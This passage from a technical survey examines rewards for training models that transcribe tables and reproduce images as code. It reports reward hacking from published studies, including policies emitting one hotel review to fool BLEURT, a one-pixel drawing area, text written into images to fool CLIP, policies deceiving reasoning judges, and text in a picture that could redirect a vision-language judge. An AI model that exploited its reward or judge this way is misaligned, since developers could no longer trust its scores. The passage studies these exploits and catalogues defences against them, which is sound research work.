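Machine translation had the same failure before language models became common as judges. Researchers in that field had long used metrics as rewards, starting with ones that counted words shared with a reference. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that this led to output that contained the right words but wasn't fluent. Learned metrics that compared meanings reduced the problem, so it became natural to test each new metric as a reward.

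BLEURT, one of these, is a language model trained to predict human ratings from a translation and a reference. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained translation systems to maximise its score. For each sentence, the system produced 12 candidate translations, and training shifted probability towards the higher-scoring ones. For English to German, the BLEURT score rose by 15%, while BLEU, a metric based on words shared with the reference, fell to zero.

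The system had learned to produce a clumsy German hotel review praising the location and the helpful staff, whatever the English sentence was about. BLEURT scored this text 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the single letter "a". On a test set of 3,003 sentences, the two most common versions of the review appeared 689 and 386 times, making up more than a third of the output.

Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation system's training data, which made such sentences easy for the system to produce. They think BLEURT's training data had a related bias. This fits the invented example above, where a trick must both occur in the policy's output and score well before training can reinforce it. It also suggests looking for a judge's weaknesses among phrases common in the policy's training data, which for a table model might be standard headers or a row of dashes.

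The failure depended on the metric and the language. Training on COMET, another learned metric, lowered BLEU by 15% but raised most of the other learned metrics, which is more like a change of style than a collapse in quality. Even BLEURT worked reasonably well for translation into English, so a developer who had tested it only in that direction would have missed the failure. Yan and colleagues improved the results by combining metrics or by adding the ordinary training loss, which rewards the exact words of the reference.

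### Rewards based on rubrics

For answers with no single reference, developers often write a rubric for each prompt and have a judge decide whether the answer meets each criterion. Each decision is narrower than an overall grade, which might make the judge harder to fool. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of this so far, because it separates errors by the judge from errors in the rubric.

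In one study, researchers trained a policy on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. On the medical criteria, the weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) agreed with a panel of three leading models 83% of the time, and the strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) agreed 92% of the time. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

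On a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge, whose agreement was nine percentage points higher, was still improving at the end.

The two judges made the same kinds of error, though the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common error, at a third of all cases, was marking a criterion with two requirements as met when the answer met only one. A criterion such as "the header spans both columns and gives the unit" should therefore be split in two.

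A better judge did not correct the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the untrained model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should contain, so adding material nearly always raised the score. A rubric for tables that lists only the facts in the picture would have the same fault, because it would not penalise an invented extra row.

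Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy for each configuration, and their panel also consists of learned judges, which can be wrong in the same way as the training judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained against judges that reason before scoring could earn high scores from a stronger gold judge by deceiving it too. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges simply over-optimised, even when the judge was larger or had a rubric. But a deceived panel would be expected to favour the trained policy, and Mahmoud and colleagues' panel favoured the untrained one, which makes their finding of lower quality more credible.

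Leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step is a simple way to make rubric rewards harder to exploit. The trainer must use the same criteria for all rollouts in a group, since GRPO compares their scores. In *Rubric Dropout*, leaving out about half the criteria raised the average gold score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The best score during training hardly changed, and the gold score still fell after its peak, though less steeply. The method therefore reduces the harm from stopping late, but choosing when to stop still matters.

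### A reliable rule or a hardened judge

*DeepSeek-R1* argues for using rules instead of neural reward models on reasoning tasks because policies can learn to exploit a reward model, which then needs retraining. Retraining takes a great deal of computing power and complicates the whole training process. The retraining argument is strong where a rule recognises nearly all correct answers, since a judge can then add very little, but it is weaker where the rule rejects a large share of them.

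One argument for a learned judge is that it lets a policy learn from answers that no rule can check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared judges with rules in training and found a strong judge highly important when answers were difficult to verify, as equations and other mathematical expressions often are. The choice mattered much less for the numerical answers typical of competitions. Even a good judge may bring only a small gain. Gupta and Joshi mention one that was far more accurate than a rule on fixed answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

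The best evidence that hardening a judge can work during training comes from a set of GRPO runs. Fine-tuning the judge on empty answers that had fooled it reduced the average number of false acceptances from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses those answers had caused. But a new search still found answers that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so an unknown number of weaknesses remain after hardening. It seems reasonable to rely on a hardened judge for a short run with an independent check, but not for a long run without supervision.

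For tables, a developer can usually combine rules with a judge. The hybrid that Huang and colleagues used reduces false rejections, but it gives no protection against false acceptances, because every wrong answer fails the rule and goes on to the judge. It is safer to make some rules compulsory. A program can require that the markup parses and has the same number of rows and columns as the reference, and it can compare all plain numbers and words itself. The program then sends the judge only the formula cells whose text differs from the reference. *DocPO*'s requirement that a formula must compile removes some of the nonsense in these cells, but a lone colon still compiles, so the judge's training data should also include empty and truncated formulas labelled as wrong.

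## Building a reward that renders the output and compares images

A re-rendering reward turns the policy's markup back into an image and scores how closely that image matches the input picture. Unlike a reward computed from the markup itself, it needs no reference markup, and nobody has to decide which differences in notation matter. The method works for anything a program can draw from code, though most published experiments concern charts, web pages and vector graphics rather than tables.

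### From markup to a score

The trainer first runs the markup in a renderer, such as a browser for HTML or a compiler for LaTeX. The renderer must behave identically every time, because GRPO amplifies small differences between rollouts. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser set-up for training models to write web pages. The browser runs without access to files or the network, uses local copies of fonts and images, seeds timers and animations so that they always run the same way, and stops any page that exceeds a time limit. It takes three full-page screenshots, one second apart, to capture movement, but a table needs only one.

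Markup that fails to render should earn the lowest possible reward. For ReLook, Li and colleagues give zero, the bottom of their scale, if any required screenshot is invalid. The share of outputs that rendered rose from about 40% at the start of training to about 80% at the end. The image score in Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, however, runs from −1 to 1, so a failed render that earned 0 would beat a poor but valid drawing. Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *IR4RL*, use the same score and give −1 to blank or malformed output.

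The two images must then have the same size. The trainer should set that size, because when Rodriguez and colleagues let their policy choose it, the policy learned to exploit that freedom. Ling and colleagues, in *Table2LaTeX-RL*, convert both images to greyscale, resize them to the same dimensions and align their rows and columns. Resizing can spread a local error across the whole image. If an output has 11 rows instead of 10 and the trainer squeezes it to the height of the target image, almost every row ends up in the wrong place.

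Ling and colleagues make their target image by compiling the reference LaTeX, so a perfect output can match it exactly. If the target is a scan, even perfect markup will fall short of the full score, because the scan has its own fonts, line widths and margins.

Finally, the trainer compares the images and combines the result with any other terms. For ReLook, Li and colleagues multiply the visual score by a length factor that falls from 1 at 12,000 tokens to 0 at 14,000. Most other methods add weighted terms, but the weights alone can be misleading about how much each term affects training. *Learning Only with Images* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents RRVF, which gives visual similarity a weight of 0.2, correct formatting 0.8 and use of a rendering tool 1.0. Once every rollout in a group has the right format and uses the tool fully, the two larger terms cancel out and the visual score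 alone determines the ranking.

Summing reward terms can also reinforce an error. A table with the wrong structure but good content and style may still score above its group's average, and training then makes the wrong structure more likely along with the good content and style. *CSPO* avoids this by applying each component's reward only to the tokens that produce that component. A score for a whole image has the same weakness as a sum, because a single number covers every cell.

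### Equal pictures earn equal rewards

The input image is also the target, so developers need no reference code and can train on scans and screenshots whose source code is unavailable. For RRVF, Chen and colleagues used 1,800 chart images and 2,000 web-page screenshots. The web-page run needed no other training data. For charts, they first fine-tuned the policy on 1,913 dialogues written by GPT-4o, because the policy kept making format errors when it called the rendering tool.

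Two programs that draw the same picture earn the same reward. Edit distance scored a correct cell with `<strong>` instead of `<b>` below a cell with a wrong number, but the correct cell renders as the same image as the reference. The many ways of writing a fraction in LaTeX also render as the same image.

The reward also scores markup with the wrong structure as highly as correct markup if the two look the same when rendered. In a table without borders, a left-aligned "Revenue" can look the same whether its cell spans two columns or has an empty cell beside it. This may not matter to someone republishing the table, but a program reading the version with the empty cell would lose the "Revenue" label for 2025. Detecting this error requires a structural term in the reward, which usually requires a reference.

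### Why such a reward should be harder to hack

A judge that reads text receives everything the policy writes, including the word "Solution" with nothing after it. With a re-rendering reward, the policy can influence the judge only through the rendered image. Comments and hidden attributes don't appear in that image, and an empty opening phrase produces a nearly blank one. The policy can still draw words in the image, and a policy exploited this in a related task that Rodriguez and colleagues studied.

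The score also depends on the particular input, so a single fixed table should fail because it can't look like thousands of different pictures. But this protection depends on how well the comparison detects mismatches. BLEURT received a different reference for every sentence and still gave high scores to the same hotel review.

A third advantage is that the judge can detect copying errors. If the policy writes 13.4 for 18.4, the judge only has to detect a difference between the two images. Chen and colleagues base RRVF on this "asymmetry of verification", meaning that checking a drawing against its original is much easier than writing the code for it. Their judge was a general vision-language model with 72 billion parameters. When it wrote chart code itself, it scored 47.30 on ChartMimic, a benchmark for reproducing charts. The seven-billion-parameter policy they trained with it rose from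 38.17 to 64.36, so a policy can learn to do a task better than the judge that trains it.

The results are strong evidence that the reward trains a policy to write code that runs, but weaker evidence that it makes the charts more accurate. The share of the policy's charts that ran rose from 68.8% to 97.8%, which a renderer can check without a judge, though the GPT-4o dialogues may have contributed to the rise. If ChartMimic counts failed charts as zero, the average score of the charts that ran rose only from 55 to 66. Supervised training on reference code reached 87 by the same calculation, though only 69% of its charts ran and those may have been the easier ones. On another benchmark, which reports working charts separately, the policy's text score on those charts fell from 50.8 to 41.5. Chen and colleagues point out that a model whose code runs more often is also scored on harder charts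 in such a comparison.

The main limit of all three arguments is that a learned judge may be comparing the images. Rendering restricts what a policy can show the judge, but it does not make the judge read images more accurately. Training can still lead the policy to exploit the judge's errors, such as misreading small digits, just as it does with a text judge.

### What each comparison notices and ignores

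Suppose a black-and-white picture of a table has 120,000 pixels, of which 6,000 are black. One rollout reproduces the layout exactly but gets a digit wrong, which changes 12 pixels. Another gets every cell right, but its markup sets a slightly wider margin, which moves the whole table one pixel to the right. With thin strokes, this harmless shift can change 6,000 pixels. Counting the pixels that differ gives an error of 0.01% for the wrong digit and 5% for the shift, so the correct table gets a penalty 500 times as large.

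Rodriguez and colleagues use a more refined pixel score. They rescale each image so that its pixel values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then compute

image reward = 1 − (average squared difference between the pixels),

with any result below −1 raised to −1. The rescaling makes the score ignore overall brightness and contrast, which helps with scans. It also gives the score a simple meaning. The average squared difference of two such images is 1 + 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their pixels, so the reward is 2ρ − 1. An image unrelated to the input gets about −1, and a correlation of 0.5 gives zero.

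In the example, the wrong digit scores 0.998 and the shifted table −0.05, assuming the number of black pixels stays the same. If both rollouts are in one GRPO group, training favours the wrong number. If all rollouts had the same shift, its penalty would cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, but the correct digit would no longer line up with the target, and a wrong digit might overlap the target just as well. The penalty for a wrong number also depends on the layout, since writing 118.4 for 18.4 may widen the column and move everything to its right, while writing 13.4 moves nothing.

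Edge maps reduce the sensitivity to shifts. Rodriguez and colleagues apply a Canny edge detector, which keeps only the outlines of shapes, then thicken the outlines and blur them with a filter 13 pixels wide. Fill colours and small movements then have little effect on the comparison. But in small print, a blur that wide would also remove most of the difference between a 3 and an 8.

**SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images. For windows x and y, it is

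SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ( (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂) ),

where μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance and σₓᵧ the covariance. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the formula stable when a window is nearly uniform. The final score is the average over all windows. Two blank windows score 1, so a mostly white table starts with a high score. If the example image consists of 1,875 windows of 8 × 8 pixels and the wrong digit reduces two of them to zero, the average falls by only 0.001.

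Ling and colleagues found the usual wavelet-based version of SSIM less effective on sparse black-and-white tables, so they adapted it. Their version separates average brightness from horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail, computes SSIM for each, and averages the four results. An output earns one point if this score exceeds 0.6, and another if the structural part of TEDS exceeds 0.9. The structural part ignores the text in the cells, and a wrong digit is very unlikely to push the visual score below 0.6. The policy therefore gains almost nothing by correcting a wrong digit, although it may still learn a great deal about layout from this reward.

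**Embedding similarity** uses a pretrained vision model to turn each image into a vector, then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Rodriguez and colleagues use DreamSim, which combines the outputs of three such models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. They found that it favours overall likeness over pixel accuracy, so a one-pixel shift should barely change the score, but a wrong digit may barely change it either. They also found CLIP a poor reward for drawings made from text descriptions, because drawings of simple shapes look unlike the natural images on which CLIP was trained. Tables look even less like those images. The reward formula they print, 1 − 2 × similarity, falls as the images become more alike, so it works as a reward only if "similarity" there means a distance.

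**Object matching** compares the things in a picture instead of its pixels. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ChartEditor*, trained a model to change a chart according to written instructions. For each type of object, such as bars or points, a program scores every pairing of an object in the output with one in the reference, using overlapping area for bars and distance for points. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and

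score for the type = (sum of the matched similarities) / (the larger number of objects).

If the reference has three bars, the output has four, and the matched pairs score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 2.7/4 = 0.675. The extra bar lowers the score even though the other three are nearly right. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores for each type, and is zero if the code doesn't run.

This method would solve the problem in the pixel example if it were applied to tables. If each cell's text were an object that had to match exactly, a wrong digit in a table of 40 cells would lower the score by 1/40, however few pixels it changed, and a small shift would lower it very little. However, the program needs a list of the reference's objects, which usually means having the reference's code. Adding the rendering reward to rewards for format and working code raised the ChartEditor model's average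 score from 54.6 to 58.1. The benchmark uses closely related object matching, which probably favours this reward, but its two main measures also had correlations of 0.71 to 0.86 with human judgments.

**A general vision-language model** is the most flexible option for comparing images because you can instruct it to ignore margins and check every number, though how reliably it does so depends on the model. In RRVF, the judge returns a score, and during training a model also describes the differences in words so that the policy can revise its code. In one example, the feedback described a missing slice effect in a pie chart, then the wrong colours, and the score rose from 75 to 83 to 85. In the tests, the policy had one attempt and no feedback.

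ReLook's judge compares screenshots with a written request rather than a target image. As a precaution, Li and colleagues used one model as the judge in training and a different one for evaluation. On 300 web tasks, the judge's reward raised the score from 21.59 to 24.89, and adding the rule that failed renders earn nothing raised it to 25.84. The score reached 27.88 when training also kept a revision only if the judge scored it above all earlier attempts. But that figure includes the judge's help at test time, and without that help the same policy scored 25.44. Keeping only the highest-scoring revisions is also a kind of best-of-n, so it selects for the judge's errors as well as for better pages. In a blind comparison on 100 tasks, five annotators preferred the ReLook policy's page on 50 and the original model's on 20, with no difference on 30, which suggests that much of the gain was real.

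### A rendering reward for vector graphics

The most detailed study of a re-rendering reward, by Rodriguez and colleagues, concerns SVG, a format that describes a drawing as code for lines, curves and fills. They fine-tuned vision-language models on 1.7 million pairs of images and SVG code, then trained them with a method they call reinforcement learning from rendering feedback (RLRF). The RLRF stage ran for 500 steps on about 16,000 images, with 32 images per step and 64 rollouts per image, and took about three days on 32 high-end processors. Results improved as the number of rollouts per image rose from 8 to 64, with no sign of levelling off.

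The reward is a weighted sum of the pixel score, its edge-map version, DreamSim on the images and on their edges, and a term for length. With L for the output's length and L* for the reference's, the length term is

1 − ( max(0, L − L*/2) / L* )².

The length term gives 0.75 to an output as long as the reference code and 0 to one 1.5 times as long. The full reward therefore still depends partly on a reference. The length term also caused some runs to collapse into ever shorter drawings.

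Rodriguez and colleagues trained without a KL penalty and found that the reward kept rising instead of levelling off early. The policy's results on test images also improved, which matters because a faster rise in the proxy reward would not by itself justify dropping the penalty. They also compute the advantage by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so a tiny difference between two scores stays tiny.

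On 500 difficult test images, the seven-billion-parameter model's average pixel error fell from 8.60 to 4.01, and its SSIM rose from 79.4 to 89.2 on a scale of 100. Its code went from an average of about 2,800 tokens longer than the reference to about 250 tokens longer. These scores are for the drawing with the lowest pixel error out of five generated per image, so a single drawing should score somewhat worse.

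They compared different rewards on the three-billion-parameter model:

| Reward used in training | Pixel error (lower is better) | SSIM | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (supervised training only) | 7.48 | 78.40 | 92.60 |
| pixel score | 4.77 | 88.25 | 95.85 |
| pixel score and edge maps | 4.50 | 88.25 | 95.65 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 87.90 | 95.90 |
| all terms | 4.55 | 88.45 | 96.00 |

For these drawings, any one of these rewards brought most of the gain, though Rodriguez and colleagues recommend the full combination. DreamSim alone, which doesn't measure pixel accuracy, reduced the pixel error almost as much as the pixel score did. The choice of reward may matter more for tables, where a small mark can change the meaning. The comparison takes the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any decline from over-optimisation later in training. The starting error is also uncertain,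 because the main results give a different figure, 9.48.

The results on icons, which neither training stage had used, are more relevant to tables because many of the icons are thin black lines on a white background. The larger model's pixel error on this set rose from 6.16 to 7.38 and its SSIM fell from 88.3 to 81.6, while its DINO similarity rose from 85.2 to 90.0. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that slightly misplaced thin strokes change many pixels without making an icon look much worse, as in the shifted table above. The higher DINO similarity is weak support for this, because the policy was trained to score well on DreamSim, which contains a DINO model. LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference that was not part of the reward, also improved, but only from 13.4 to 12.1. The drawings may have come to look more like the originals while reproducing them less exactly, which would be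 a poor result for a table.

### Scoring the drawing while it is unfinished

A reward for the finished image doesn't show which part of the code caused an error. In September 2026, Kaduri and colleagues proposed rendering the drawing after every command and rewarding the change in its similarity to the input. If the pixel similarity score goes from 0.20 to 0.50 after one command and to 0.45 after the next, the first earns +0.30 and the second −0.05. Each token receives credit for later changes, multiplied by λ for each token of distance. At λ = 0.9, a change ten tokens later counts for 35% of its value. The trainer multiplies this credit by 10 and adds it to the usual advantage from the finished image.

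They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter SVG model in several ways and tested it on illustrations and icons:

| Training | Pixel error, illustrations | Pixel error, icons |
|---|---|---|
| supervised only | 5.11 | 5.80 |
| reward for the finished image | 5.08 | 4.12 |
| reward for each change | 2.27 | 2.20 |
| both | 1.17 | 1.23 |

People who saw the input next to two results preferred the combined method to the finished-image reward in 74% of comparisons, so the gain is not just an artefact of the pixel measure. The extra rendering took about half of each training step, but the method still did better on almost every measure after equal training time. However, Kaduri and colleagues used 16 rollouts per image instead of 64, so their finished-image runs are a weaker version of RLRF and may understate what that reward can do.

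The method also improved a model that writes TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams, but nobody has reported using it for tables. The method works only if unfinished code renders as a meaningful picture. A browser can display half an HTML table, but each new row may change the column widths and move everything above it. A correct row could then lower the pixel score, so a table model would probably need fixed column widths or a comparison that tolerates movement.

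## How policies exploit image-based rewards

A re-rendering reward depends on the renderer's settings, on what the comparison ignores and, if a model makes the comparison, on that model's mistakes. Policies have exploited all three. Some of the published cases come from tasks like the table task, where the policy must reproduce a picture. In others, the policy gets only a written prompt, and a judge decides whether the new picture fits it. An exploit that works without a target picture may fail when the output is compared with one.

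### A drawing area of one pixel

Rodriguez and colleagues found that their policy exploited the renderer while they were training it to reproduce pictures as SVG. An SVG file declares a "viewBox", the part of its coordinate system that the drawing occupies. Their program originally used the viewBox's dimensions as the size of the rendered image in pixels, and resized the input picture to match. The policy learned to declare a 1-by-1 viewBox, so both images lost nearly all their detail and the score rose, although the drawings were no better.

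The pixel score subtracts each image's mean, so a one-pixel greyscale image always becomes zero. Any two such images therefore match perfectly, provided the program avoids dividing by a zero variance. Less extreme shrinking also hides errors. Reducing a 600 × 200 picture of a table to 6 × 2 makes each new pixel the average of 10,000 old ones. A wrong digit that changes 12 of the old pixels then alters a new pixel's brightness by at most 0.12% of the full range. That is about a third of one step on the usual 256-level scale, so the change will often disappear in rounding.

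The two tiny images did match, so the fault lay in the renderer's settings, not the comparison. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by always rendering at the size and proportions of the input image. A small viewBox is then harmless, because the renderer scales the drawing up. Others choose the settings in advance. *RULER* (Ran, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) renders every drawing at 512 × 512 pixels on a white background. In *CodingDINO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the task, not the generated program, determines the output size, the camera position and the time of each video frame.

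A table model could gain the same freedom if the trainer cropped each screenshot to the table and resized the target to match, because HTML can set a table's width. The trainer should also check for blank output. Ran and colleagues treat a drawing as blank if its mean squared difference from a white image is below 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a nearly empty drawing can still pass this check with about 26 black pixels.

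### Differences that the comparison ignores

Embedding similarity stays high after small shifts because models such as DINO and CLIP learn to ignore changes of position and size. Liu and colleagues point out that this tolerance is wrong for charts, where moving a bubble changes the data. In one of their examples, DINO similarity was above 0.99 even though the colour bar, the y-axis and the positions of the bubbles were wrong.

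A policy trained on such a score earns almost no reward for correcting these errors. It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. Yu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to reproduce pictures and videos as code, using a reward based on DINO features and estimated depth. On a web page benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the score for matching content blocks from 0.840 to 0.877 and the colour score from 0.856 to 0.934. Neither score uses DINO, so the policy was not simply exploiting DINO. These results suggest that DINO can be good enough for web page layout, but they don't show that it would detect a wrong digit.

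*Chart2SVG* (2026) uses three measures that are more sensitive to position: SSIM, a score based on pixel error, and foreground overlap. Foreground overlap divides the number of pixels that belong to the drawing in both images by the number that belong to it in at least one, so a white background can't inflate it. In the earlier example of a table with 6,000 black pixels, if a wrong digit removes six black pixels and adds six others, the overlap is 5,994/6,006, or 0.998. A harmless one-pixel shift that leaves half the black pixels in place gives 3,000/9,000, or 0.33, so foreground overlap still penalises the shift far more than the wrong digit. For tables, a better defence is to keep a tolerant image score for the layout and check the text of the cells separately.

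An image score also ignores any code that doesn't change the picture. *RefineSVG* (2026) reports that the policy tended to accumulate redundant elements during training, and adds a reward for shorter code. A length reward can cause its own problems, as it did when Rodriguez and colleagues saw drawings become ever shorter in some runs. Their formula gives the maximum score to any output up to half as long as the reference, so it doesn't discourage further shrinking. They tried a fixed score of −1 below that length, but found training more stable when they started the length term at a weight of 0.1 and raised it gradually.

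### Writing the prompt into the picture

In separate runs, Rodriguez and colleagues gave the policy only a written description. With rewards based on CLIP, which measured how well the drawing matched the description, the policy learned to write the description inside the drawing using SVG's text element.

Here the renderer worked correctly, but the learned comparison failed. The policy could get a high score more easily by writing "a purple clipboard" than by drawing one. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes CLIP's susceptibility to written words to this training. *QuISE* (2026) describes earlier work in which a misleading label in a picture overrode what the picture showed.

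Rodriguez and colleagues removed text elements before rendering and added a vision-language model as a judge. Removing these elements blocks only the easiest way to put text in the image, since a policy could still draw letters out of lines. It is also useless for tables, where the text is the content.

A vision-language judge does not reliably prevent the exploit either. Ran and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter policy to draw from prompts, and had such a judge score each drawing on a rubric written for that prompt. With their standard rubric, a separate judge's average score for illustrations rose from 0.432 to 0.693. They also tried a rubric that was stricter about structure, had no style criteria, and subtracted points for readable hints. With this rubric, the policy increasingly wrote words from the prompt into its drawings, and the separate judge's score reached only 0.536.

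The penalty, which had a weight of −2, may have been too small. If the other five criteria had weights of 5, which is typical of the standard rubric, the full penalty would subtract 2/25, or 0.08, from the reward. A written word that raised one criterion from 0.3 to 0.8 would add 0.10. Ran and colleagues conclude instead that covering several aspects of quality matters at least as much as strict scoring.

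Wang and colleagues describe other ways that policies exploit judges in image generation. Some policies produce enormous text overlays to satisfy a reward for rendering text. Some 3D generators produce objects with several front faces, which a judge that sees only 2D views does not penalise.

### Distorted shapes under every reward

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, with several rewards and tracked other measures of quality. HPS is a model trained to predict which images people prefer. Grounding DINO is an object detector that checks whether the image contains the things named in the prompt. ORM is a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt.

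Each reward mainly improved its own kind of score. Training on HPS raised the preference and aesthetic scores but lowered the prompt-matching scores, and the images became oversaturated. The measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the prompt-matching scores but lowered the preference and aesthetic scores, and the images became simple scenes centred on the named objects. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) found similar trade-offs. Training on PickScore, another preference model, tended to reduce image quality, and training on a reward for readable text slightly harmed aesthetics.

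Each of these falling scores comes from an imperfect model, so they don't prove that the images got worse overall. On a benchmark where GPT-4o rated the images, HPS training improved the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro in realism, aesthetics and consistency with the prompt. The seven-billion-parameter version is better evidence of over-optimisation, because HPS training raised its aesthetic rating from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and consistency from 0.43 to 0.42.

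Distorted shapes appeared under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had visible artifacts. A model was correct if it scored the clean image higher, and a tie counted as half correct.

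| Model | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS preferred the undistorted image about half the time, and the aesthetic model preferred the distorted image more often than not. ORM and Grounding DINO usually gave both images the same score, which neither rewards nor penalises the distortion. When their scores differed, they preferred the undistorted image about three quarters of the time.

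Hong and colleagues built a judge called ArtifactReward to fill this gap. It asks an existing vision-language model whether the image contains artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Rather than retrain the model, they used a program that repeatedly rewrote the instruction in response to the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled images and kept the versions that worked best. The 80% may therefore be somewhat optimistic for images unlike the ones they collected.

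### What combining rewards repaired

Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier and more balanced gains than either alone. GPT-4o rated the smaller model's images 0.32 for consistency and 0.48 for realism, compared with 0.30 and 0.45 under HPS alone. But the images still had oversaturated colours and distorted shapes, since neither reward reliably detected the distortions. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.60 to 0.52. Realism rose in all ten comparisons, across five reward settings and both model sizes, which makes the result fairly convincing even though GPT-4o is itself a learned judge.

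Combining rewards can also make the output worse if one component is easy to inflate. Ran and colleagues trained a policy to draw icons using a weighted sum of CLIP, HPS and an aesthetic score. The aesthetic score rose from 4.4 to 6.2, while the separate judge's rating fell from 0.395 to 0.262, below that of the untrained model. The policy had learned to cover its drawings with overlapping strokes and repeated decoration, and the average drawing grew from about 300 tokens to 6,300.

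How the trainer combines the rewards also matters. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a preference model on about five million human votes and used it to train FLUX.2, an image generator with 32 billion parameters. When the preference model supplied the only reward, its score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell, so even five million votes did not prevent over-optimisation. Adding checklists of what each image should and shouldn't contain produced a policy whose images Gemini preferred to the original model's in 64.2% of comparisons.

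Ban and colleagues then examined 205 of this policy's failures. They repeatedly found unrequested garbled text, and photorealism where the prompt asked for another style. They wrote a detector for each fault and compared two ways of using the detectors. Adding the detectors' outputs to the reward produced a policy that won 52.6% of comparisons, while using them as a veto produced one that won 63.5%. Under the veto, a flagged image loses any above-average preference score, but an unflagged image gets no bonus, so the policy can't gain extra reward just by satisfying the detectors.

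The veto did not improve on the 64.2% reached without detectors, though the policies trained with and without them had different strengths. Averaging the two policies' weights gave a model that won 66.0%. In blind votes by real users, this model rated 69 Elo points above the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The whole method's improvement is therefore not just an artefact of the learned judges.

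### Which exploits could affect a table model

The small drawing area is the exploit most likely to carry over to tables, because it arose in a task with an input picture. Exploits from prompt-only tasks, such as duplicated limbs in generated images, may not carry over, because those tasks have no target image to compare the output with. If a table model wrote a description of the table into its output or duplicated a column, the image would look less like the target.

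A vision-language judge makes a related exploit possible because it reads the words in the picture. *QuISE* describes attacks in which text inside an image gives a model a new task. The hypothetical note to the judge described earlier could work the same way, although Rodriguez and colleagues reported the text exploit only in runs without an input picture.

| Class of exploit | What it could look like in a table | Defence |
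|---|---|---|
| Renderer settings | The markup changes the table's width and so the scale of the comparison | Fix the window, fonts and image size; give blank and failed renders the lowest reward |
| Comparison invariances | A wrong digit or a moved header barely changes the embedding similarity | Add a separate check of the cell text and structure |
| Judge errors | The judge misses an invented row or believes a note written in the table | Add a judge that detects the fault; veto known exploits |

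Fixing the renderer settings can rule out a whole class of exploits in advance. A veto covers only faults that someone has already noticed, so the trainer has to keep inspecting high-scoring outputs for new ones.

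## Comparing text-matching, embedding and trained visual rewards in training

The fairest way to compare rewards is to train copies of one policy, change only the reward, and test all the copies on the same pictures. Liu and colleagues came close to this in March 2026. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model with eight billion parameters, to transcribe tables. They rewarded one copy using TEDS, another using DINO similarity, and a third using Visual-ERM, a judge they built for the purpose. They made similar comparisons for charts and vector graphics.

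### How Visual-ERM turns visible errors into a reward

Visual-ERM is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-VL-8B, the same model as the policy. It compares the original picture with the one rendered from the policy's output and lists the differences. For a table, each entry has a type (layout, text or numeric), a short description and a severity from 1 (barely affects reading) to 3 (could seriously mislead a reader). The judge never sees the markup and needs no reference.

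Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the judge, Visual-ERM, on about 340,000 pairs of images, 125,000 of them showing tables. For some pairs, a language model inserted errors into correct markup. For others, Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed the image, making mistakes that should resemble the policy's at the start of training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then compared the images in each pair and listed the differences, and Visual-ERM learned to reproduce these lists. Automatic checks removed entries that referred to nonexistent parts of the image or conflicted with the structure of the reference code.

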